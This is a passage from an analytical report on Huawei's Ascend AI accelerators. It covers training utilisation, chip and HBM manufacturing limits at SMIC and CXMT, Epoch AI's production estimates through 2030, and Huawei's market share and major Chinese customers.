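Better software alone can produce a gain of this size. *SLAI T-Rex* raised MFU on CloudMatrix384 from 11.67% to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold improvement, without changing the network. The team divided the model differently, moved some data to the CPUs' memory and rewrote slow parts of the code. This result makes 35% believable for Huawei's machines. It also shows how much any claimed gain depends on how well the engineers had tuned the original system.

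Utilisation can be low on Nvidia chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for training on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A faster chip can also do more work at lower utilisation. A B300 at 21% delivers about 470 trillion useful 16-bit operations per second, while a 950PR at 35% delivers about 170 trillion, so Huawei would need nearly three 950PRs to match one B300.

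Xu told the journalists that tests had verified a large improvement in MFU and that leading model developers liked this most about training on the 950. He gave no numbers, and Liao's paper on Peerium contains no training measurements. A published result from training a named model on a 950 cluster, with the chip count and number format, would be much stronger evidence.

### Which workloads suit the design

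Mixture-of-experts models suit this kind of system best. Each layer of such a model contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and read, which helps when the chips are weak. But the chips must constantly send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. Epoch AI notes that these messages are small, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of any single link.

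Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way on CloudMatrix384, with one expert on each die. Each chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second in prefill and generated 1,943 tokens per second in decode, with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. When they required less than 15 milliseconds, decode fell to 538 tokens per second. They report that the 910C handled more tokens per second, relative to its peak arithmetic speed, than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. The 910C has an advantage on this measure in decode because it has almost as much memory bandwidth as an H100 but a lower peak arithmetic speed.

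The training results from Shenzhen also support the design. Exchanges between the model's experts took 7.6% of the chips' running time, even before tuning. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such exchanges took about 47% on average. The systems and models differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the fast network helped.

Models without experts gain less from linking thousands of chips. Tensor and sequence parallelism produce 97% of the traffic in Huawei's analysis, and tensor parallelism usually needs no more than 64 chips, which fit in one Huawei cabinet or one Nvidia rack. Very long texts are an exception because their traffic spreads across several cabinets. Outside AI, Liao rates the design a very strong fit for simulations that repeat many independent trials, but weak for searching irregular networks of linked data, where almost every step may need data from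 a distant chip.

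## What limits the number of chips Huawei can make

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, so it needs to produce very many. Every finished Ascend needs working logic dies, working high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them, and whichever is scarcest limits the total. In 2026 that is most likely HBM, though logic dies could become the limit soon afterwards.

### Printing logic dies without EUV

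A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. The best machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows them to print very fine lines. SMIC cannot buy these machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones, which can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure.

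SMIC makes finer lines by multi-patterning. It prints a line, coats both sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two lines where there was one. Repeating these steps gives four. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. The processor's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, which requires the fourfold version. TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only the twofold version.

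Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Huawei's latest Ascend chips use N+3. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6 with 108 million. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin at about 224 million.

Multi-patterning needs more masks and more steps, and an error in any step can ruin a die. Each new pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the same process in the same phone processor, and one of the firm's analysts told readers of Tom's Hardware to expect "significant yield challenges". SMIC does not publish its yields, so all outside yield figures are assumptions.

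Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, but SMIC would probably have to use fourfold patterning on at least one more layer of wires. They expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the last one.

### Why the 950 has smaller dies than the 910C

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that gives a 70% yield for a phone die of 137 square millimetres gives only 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres.

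Applying that defect density to Huawei's AI chips shows why the company shrank its dies.

| | 910C | 950 series |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| 16-bit speed per wafer | 5.5 PFLOPS | 12 PFLOPS |

*The yields follow from Epoch AI's example and are not measurements.*

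A 950PR is slower than a 910C on 16-bit numbers, but on these assumptions a wafer of 950 dies provides more than three times as many chips and over twice as much total 16-bit computing power. Actual yields should be higher for both, because Huawei can switch off faulty cores and sell the die as a lower grade. This would reduce the smaller die's advantage but not eliminate it.

Huawei had less reason to use smaller dies in the 910C because many of that chip's dies came from TSMC, whose process was more mature, before the supply was cut off. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a possible answer to SMIC's limits.

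### How many wafers SMIC can supply

Published estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei Asia's sources put the whole country's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SMIC does not label any of its factories as advanced, so outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is more accurate.

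The share of chipmaking capacity Huawei needs depends heavily on which estimate is right. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950-series chips in 2026. By a rough calculation, using the yields above and assuming one package in five fails, those chips need about 4,500 wafers a month. Epoch AI also expects 430,000 of the older 910Cs, which would need another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies this year. The total of about 11,000 wafers a month is less than a fifth of SMIC's capacity by SemiAnalysis's estimate, but more than half of the national output by Nikkei's.

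Huawei probably needs fewer wafers than that in 2026, because it may already have many of the 910C dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. If that is right, memory limited Huawei's production, and some logic dies were left over.

The same study estimates that, with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. That may be too optimistic. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect density, making that many would take about 73,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues must have assumed better yields, and nobody outside SMIC can say whether that assumption was correct.

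Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's AI chips compete for production lines with phone processors and with chips from Cambricon, a Chinese rival that aimed to make half a million AI chips in 2026. Central and local governments help decide how much capacity each company gets, according to Nikkei Asia, and Huawei receives the most.

SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Total capacity grew over the quarter by the equivalent of about 9,000 large wafers a month. But these figures cover all of SMIC's manufacturing processes, most of which are old. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes co-chief executive Zhao Haijun on strong demand for AI-related chips, but his examples were power-management, controller and specialty memory chips, not AI processors.

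More capacity is planned, but its timing is uncertain. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. It also reported that three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips were due to open, one by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Once fully running, they could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these factories.

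Later reporting describes a slower start. Nikkei Asia wrote in 2026 that PengXinWei, a chipmaker linked to Huawei, was a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming for processes below 10 nanometres. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong because the government told it to. Huawei has not published output figures for any of these sites.

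### Why HBM is scarcer than logic

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory dies down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, makes vertical connections through them and stacks eight or twelve together. Thin dies crack and warp, and one bad bond can ruin a whole stack.

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of the memory maker CXMT's dies for HBM3, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, pass their tests and that 70% of the eight-layer stacks made from them work. Together, these rates give a yield of about 25%.

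Memory stacks with more layers are more likely to fail. If 70% of eight-layer stacks work and each layer fails independently, each layer succeeds about 96% of the time, so only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work. This is probably why there is a version of the 950DT with less memory. The chip has four stacks, and Epoch AI infers that they hold a total of 96 gigabytes with eight layers each and 144 gigabytes with twelve.

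In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT was due to begin limited production by the end of the year. Wang and colleagues had predicted that HBM3E would yield less than the 25% they assumed for HBM3, so CXMT is doing slightly better than they expected. But one of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

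CXMT also has a financial reason to favor ordinary memory over HBM. Ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits per wafer and, in the current shortage, higher profits. The company's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and its prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. They expect 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they think the government will press the company to give up some of that profit. A smaller Chinese maker, XMC, adds perhaps a tenth as much.

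The 950PR avoids this shortage if its memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM, as Epoch AI believes.

Price increases also point to a memory shortage. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers the reason was tight component supplies.

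### The stockpile and smuggled memory

Huawei still makes many chips with foreign HBM. The United States announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Chinese companies stockpiled it before the deadline. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks bought in total. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in the last month. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

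Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes in 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of 2025, including the memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This older memory does not suit the 950DT, so Huawei has good reason to keep making the 910C until the stock runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026.

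Smuggled memory is much harder to count. Epoch AI bases its estimate on two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of supplying China. It counts their unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled memory and converts it to gigabytes at $15 each. By this method, enough memory was smuggled in 2025 for another 150,000 910Cs, and enough in 2026 for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

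The estimate may also be too high because of the price it assumes. According to Reuters, HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual, and at a higher price the same revenue buys less memory. But the estimate covers only two companies, so it misses other routes. Wang and colleagues describe how buyers in third countries re-export HBM, and how workers recover memory from partly assembled modules that entered China legally.

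### Packaging and testing

The manufacturer tests the dies and memory stacks before assembly so it can throw away bad ones cheaply. Packaging companies then mount the good parts on an interposer and test the result. A failure at this stage can waste every part in the package, including the HBM.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. A 950DT has two logic dies and four memory stacks. If a 960DT has twice as many parts, and each carries the same risk, its packaging yield would be 80% of 80%, or 64%. Huawei would then get a fifth less output from the same memory than at an 80% yield, at least until its suppliers improved.

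Chip packaging is one of China's strengths. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and can still buy most of the machines they need. Packaging is unlikely to be the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026, though that could change with the 960 generation's larger packages.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory can support.

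| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

*The number of chips and the total computing power are Epoch AI's median estimates. The split of computing power by chip follows from its method.*

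That is about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips and, in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The 910Cs supply almost two-fifths of the year's computing power by this measure, but they depend on memory that is running out. They will be hard to replace, because Huawei would need about 670,000 more 950DTs to match their computing power, nearly three times as many as Chinese HBM can support in 2026.

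### Why other estimates differ

The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. Both figures rely at least partly on Huawei's plans, so their agreement is limited evidence that either is right. Half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of those plans and not from a model of the memory supply. Both totals could be wrong if Huawei misses its plan.

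SemiAnalysis had expected production to fall in 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei made 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, close to Epoch AI's 800,000 for that year. For 2026, they thought there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is near Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The gap between their forecast and Epoch AI's total comes mainly from the 950PR and the remaining foreign memory. They expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei found a use for the slower memory in prefill.

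Some figures are for dies, not chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Each 910C or 950 contains two dies, so that would be at most 800,000 chips, about half of what the Wall Street Journal later reported. Similarly, the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC were enough for 2.9 million 910Bs, which have one die each, but only 1.45 million 910Cs.

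The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues consider the figure far too low. It would be easier to defend if it covered only chips with newly made Chinese dies and left out the stock from TSMC, but Kessler did not describe it that way. The refutations from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are not independent, because Epoch AI takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

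The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half the number of chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei says it is also deploying a cluster of 256,000 chips. If that cluster is a separate project and uses only 950DTs, the two projects need 416,000 chips, 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The estimate could be too low, but it is more likely that some of the chips will arrive in 2027, since Xu expects large-scale supply of the 950DT to begin only around the turn of the year.

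### How much computing power an earlier 960DT adds

If HBM supply limits production, releasing the 960DT earlier than planned adds almost nothing to the total computing power Huawei can make. The 960DT doubles both the 950DT's FP8 speed, to 2 PFLOPS, and its maximum memory, to 288 gigabytes, so both chips offer about 6.9 trillion FP8 operations per second per gigabyte. The same supply of HBM is enough for only half as many 960DTs as 950DTs, which offsets the 960DT's doubled speed.

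The table applies this to the 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips | Total FP8 speed | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 144 GB | 160,000 | 160 EFLOPS | 640 PB/s |
| 960DT | 288 GB | 80,000 | 160 EFLOPS | 768 PB/s |
| 950DT | 96 GB | 240,000 | 240 EFLOPS | 960 PB/s |
| 960DT (hypothetical version) | 192 GB | 120,000 | 240 EFLOPS | 1,152 PB/s |

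*The calculation ignores differences in packaging yield and assumes that both chips can use the same memory.*

Customers would still benefit, because they would need half as many chips, and so fewer boards and links, for the same computing power. The 960DT also has 20% more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory. But if Huawei is mainly shipping the 96-gigabyte 950DT, as Epoch AI assumes, using that memory for full-sized 960DTs instead would reduce total computing power by a third.

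Huawei could avoid the loss by putting less memory in the 960DT. It has promised only "up to" 288 gigabytes, and a 192-gigabyte version would have the same ratio as the smaller 950DT. Even a cut to 244 gigabytes per chip, the amount implied by the Atlas 960E's advertised memory, would raise the total in the table from 160 to 189 EFLOPS. But the chips would hold less of a model or fewer users' conversations, so they would be worse at decode.

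Faster growth in HBM production would raise Huawei's chip output much more than releasing a chip earlier. If CXMT reaches 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027, nearly double its rate at the end of 2026, Huawei can make many more chips of either generation. Better yields would have the same effect, since raising the yield from 25% to 50% would give CXMT twice as many stacks from the same wafers.

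The memory also has to be fast enough. Each of the 950DT's four stacks delivers 1 terabyte per second. If the 960DT has eight, each must deliver 1.2 terabytes per second, roughly what standard HBM3E provides. If CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3, only the best stacks may qualify at first, and an early 960DT would waste more memory than the 950DT. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close the gap with a custom design that does not follow the industry standard.

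Logic dies could also turn out to be the limit, but even then the 960DT would not get more computing power from each wafer. If both generations use N+3, doubling the speed should take about twice as much silicon unless Huawei has found a more efficient design. A 960DT with four dies of the present size would provide about the same computing power per wafer as the 950DT. A 960DT with two dies of 800 square millimetres would provide only about a third as much, because so few of the large dies would work.

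The 960PR is the most likely exception to the HBM limit. If it avoids HBM as the 950PR does, Huawei can add computing power without waiting for CXMT's supply. Making 750,000 of them, the number of 950PRs planned for 2026, would add 750,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip's unpublished FP8 speed. The upper figure is more than Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's chips in 2026.

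To reach 8 PFLOPS at FP4 with the 950's design, it would also need four times the logic silicon, or eight of the present dies in each package. At the yields used above, 750,000 such chips would need about 12,500 wafers a month, nearly three times as many as the whole 950 series in 2026, so SMIC's output would matter as much as CXMT's.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

In its longer projection, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers grow.

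| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | About 0.12 million H100-equivalents | Just under 1 million |
| Nvidia's output | 23 million | Nearly 100 million |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

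Chinese HBM production grows quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory also keeps rising, so Huawei's share of computing power only increases from about 0.5% to 1%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's wide ranges, Nvidia has more than 20 times Huawei's computing power. Huawei's share of memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

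These shares leave out smuggled HBM and chips such as the 950PR that use other memory, which provide most of Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign on the roadmap that Huawei would use such memory again, but it wrote before Huawei announced a separate 960PR. If that chip uses cheaper memory, the 1% figure for 2028 will greatly understate Huawei's total. The new date for the 960DT has little effect on the estimate, since Epoch AI already assumed that the 960 would be Huawei's main chip in 2028.

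Even large-scale smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times Huawei's 2028 domestic supply of HBM would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

The estimate for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in some analysts' forecasts, and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei's Ascend 980 has 384 gigabytes of memory, a figure Huawei has not announced. Under these assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be a large increase, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

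### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

As HBM becomes less scarce, Huawei will gain more from adding computing power for each gigabyte of it. Its long-term plan for doing this is part of tau scaling, its effort to shorten every delay in a system, from the time a transistor takes to switch to the time a message takes to travel between cabinets. Ahmad and Wagner point out that the rest of the industry already does this under the name system-technology co-optimisation.

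LogicFolding applies the idea inside a chip. The long wires on a large die need small amplifiers, called buffers, that use space and power. Huawei splits one block of circuits across two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their tiny copper pads directly. A signal can then cross to the other die instead of travelling a long way sideways. This shortens the slowest path in the circuit, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

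Huawei reports that the 2026 Kirin, the first folded phone processor, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher clock speed. The chip does not achieve the power saving and the higher speed at the same time. Epoch AI found that Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed to 2.5 gigahertz at a lower voltage, and the higher speed at full voltage. Huawei folds only the most critical parts of the processor.

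Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors in all layers but the area of only one. By this method, it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, that target is about 295 million transistors per square millimetre, while the American company AMD's MI450X, which also stacks its dies, reaches about 460 million in 2026. Stacking two layers takes twice as much silicon for the same footprint, so LogicFolding does not reduce the number of wafers Huawei needs from SMIC.

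Folding a large AI chip will be much harder than folding a phone chip. If a phone die yields 70% and Huawei bonds two without testing them first, about half the pairs will work. With the 950's dies, at the same defect density, only about 12% of pairs would work. Epoch AI estimates around 1% for dies of 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies and bonding only good ones would avoid most of this loss, but a machine would then have to place each die separately with extreme precision. Heat is also harder to remove, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and in a stack the heat from one layer has to escape through another.

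Huawei may eventually stack memory on logic as well. Today, data enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling the length of a die's sides quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for memory connections, so larger chips are harder to keep supplied with data. Memory bonded to the face of the die could connect across the whole surface.

Huawei will release several generations of folded phone chips before the Ascend 990 in 2030, so its suppliers can first learn on small chips that run cool and sell in the tens of millions. The software for designing folded circuits is at an early stage, and researchers at Peking University recently announced a prototype. Nvidia's Feynman, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic too, on a process that fits about twice as many transistors into each layer.

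## Huawei's aim to become China's Nvidia: customers, market share and sales abroad

On 15 September 2026, two days before Wang's keynote, Huawei made public a talk that Guo Ping, chairman of its supervisory board, had given to newly hired graduates. Guo told them that Huawei's goal in computing and telecoms equipment is to become Nvidia. The transcript came from Xinsheng Community, the company's internal forum, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026).

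*Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) translates Guo as saying that Huawei's strength in this business is helping customers build good models, and that any large model in the world should run efficiently on its hardware. According to the Shanghai Securities News, he admitted that Huawei had started early on its own models without taking the lead, and credited the breakthroughs to companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek. His goal of supplying hardware for models worldwide is broader than becoming China's Nvidia.

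Wang said in his keynote that computing power is the core of Huawei's AI strategy and that the company will keep earning its money from hardware, as 董 reports. Nvidia does much the same, giving away its CUDA software and charging for the chips. But Huawei also runs a large public cloud, and Guo said that business must have competitive models of its own. That makes Huawei a rival of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, three of the companies it most wants as chip customers.

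"Becoming Nvidia" could mean selling the most chips, supplying the most computing power, being developers' default platform, or making comparable profits. Huawei is much closer to some of these goals than to others.

### Chips sold in China

The market research firm IDC estimates that about 4 million AI accelerator cards were shipped in China in 2025.

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
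|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| Other Chinese companies | About 840,000 | 21% |
| Everyone else | About 150,000 | 4% |

*IDC's figures, as 董 reports them. The last two rows and Huawei's share follow from the totals.*

Huawei was the largest Chinese supplier, but Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many cards. IDC's figure for Huawei is probably about right, because it is close to Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of about 800,000 chips made that year.

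Xu told journalists on 17 September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. In Huawei's English summary, published by LiveNews.co.nz, he says that Ascend "has surpassed" Nvidia, based on the data Huawei has collected. In the Chinese summary from China Economic Net, he says more cautiously that Ascend "should" already have done so (应该已经). In both versions, he first says that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. He gave no figures and did not specify the period or whether he was counting chips, revenue or computing power. In December, IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), citing The Register, reported without these qualifications that Huawei's share was already larger.

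Xu may well be right about sales in 2026. If Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects and sells nearly all of them at home, Nvidia's Chinese sales need to fall by only a third from their 2025 level for Huawei to pass it. The Straits Times notes that Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, are not directly available in China. But when Xu spoke in September, Huawei had yet to produce much of its output for the year, and he said at the same meeting that supply of the 950PR was not very big. For Huawei to be ahead already, Nvidia's sales would have had to fall steeply.

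He is almost certainly wrong if he meant chips in use. Nvidia shipped 1.4 million more cards than Huawei in 2025 alone, so Huawei would have to outsell it by that many in 2026 to make up for that one year. Smuggled Nvidia chips widen the gap and probably don't appear in Huawei's data, though The Straits Times describes the quantities as modest.

### Computing power sold in China

Huawei may already have been ahead in total computing power in 2025. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards were H20s, the weakened model made for China, they would provide about 326 EFLOPS, at 148 TFLOPS each on 16-bit numbers. If all of Huawei's 812,000 cards were 910Cs, they would provide about 630 EFLOPS, nearly twice as much. If they were all 910Bs, which have one logic die instead of two, the two companies would be roughly level.

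These assumptions favour Huawei, because some of the Nvidia cards were probably faster than an H20. If the Nvidia cards averaged 290 TFLOPS, even the larger of Huawei's two leads would disappear. IDC's totals, as 董 gives them, do not show which models were sold.

The result is the opposite for memory bandwidth. An H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, against about 3.2 for a 910C, so on the same assumptions Nvidia supplied 3.4 times as much bandwidth as Huawei. Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so Chinese companies that bought chips for it still got far more of what they needed from Nvidia.

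Worldwide, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia on both measures.

### Which SuperPoDs customers have

The more than 1,000 SuperPoDs that Huawei has deployed are 910C machines, according to Xu's remarks in the Chinese version of his meeting with journalists. This matches the keynote reports by 李 and TechNode.

Dong's report that they are 950 machines is also implausible, because a thousand of the 1,024-chip machines would contain just over a million chips, almost as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

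A 910C SuperPoD has up to 384 chips, so a thousand of them hold at most 384,000. Huawei had deployed about 300 SuperPoDs by September 2025, so it added roughly 700 in a year. AsiaOne reports more than 370 customers, an average of fewer than three SuperPoDs each. The customer base is broad, but selling a few hundred chips at a time is a different business from supplying the enormous data centres that account for much of Nvidia's sales.

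### The main buyers

Huawei found it easier to sell to state-owned companies than to private ones. Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reports that Huawei had struggled to sell the 910C in large numbers to big private technology companies, despite a government campaign to promote domestic chips. That began to change in March 2026, when customer tests of the 950PR went well and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it. A month later the developer DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then approached Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026).

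| Buyer | What it has ordered or plans to order | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | More than 72,000 Ascend cards for 11.7 billion yuan | Two procurement rounds |
| China Telecom | A pool of about 10,000 cards in 950 SuperPoDs | Reported as deployed |
| ByteDance | More than 40 billion yuan of Ascend chips in 2026 | Plan, from unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek | At least 160,000 950DTs | Plan, from unnamed sources |
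| Alibaba and Tencent | 950-series chips, quantity unknown | Talks or planned orders, from unnamed sources |

The figures for the two state-owned telecoms operators come from CFi, a Chinese financial site. China Mobile's purchases work out to about 162,000 yuan ($24,000) per card, which probably includes the servers that hold them. That is reasonably close to Epoch AI's assumption that a 950DT costs about $20,000, and it is one of the few public checks on that assumption. However, China Mobile may have bought other models.

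ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025 but reportedly plans to buy 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) worth. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend AI* (2025) attributes the change to a shortage of computing power caused by the interruption of H20 supplies in April 2025, and to fast-growing use of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and cloud service. At China Mobile's price, 40 billion yuan would buy about 250,000 cards, a sixth of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

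ByteDance may not get them all on time. It ordered more than 100,000 of the older 910B chips and had received only 30% of them when Reuters reported on the order, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*. Production was the problem then as well. So although large orders are good evidence that Chinese companies want Ascend chips, they don't reliably show how many the companies have.

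### Where DeepSeek's 160,000 chips come from

In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* repeat Bloomberg's report, and the article in The Straits Times is by Bloomberg, so none of the three independently confirms the plan.

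The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* seems to describe an earlier stage of Bloomberg's reporting, when neither the size of the order nor the chip model was known. According to the article, DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. The site, in Ulanqab, would draw about one gigawatt and could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

That timetable makes the number more believable, because DeepSeek would not need all 160,000 chips at once. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) says that Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order, because shortages of memory and other parts limit 950DT output to a few hundred thousand chips this year and other customers are waiting. Huawei should be selling the 960DT by the time the site opens, so DeepSeek could take some of the newer chips instead, though none of these reports suggests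 that it will.

The chips would use only a small part of the site's power capacity. If a 950DT draws 600 watts, like Huawei's Atlas 350 card, 160,000 of them need 96 megawatts. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, about 800 megawatts would remain unused. 快科技 says that DeepSeek may expand the installation later.

### Chinese rivals

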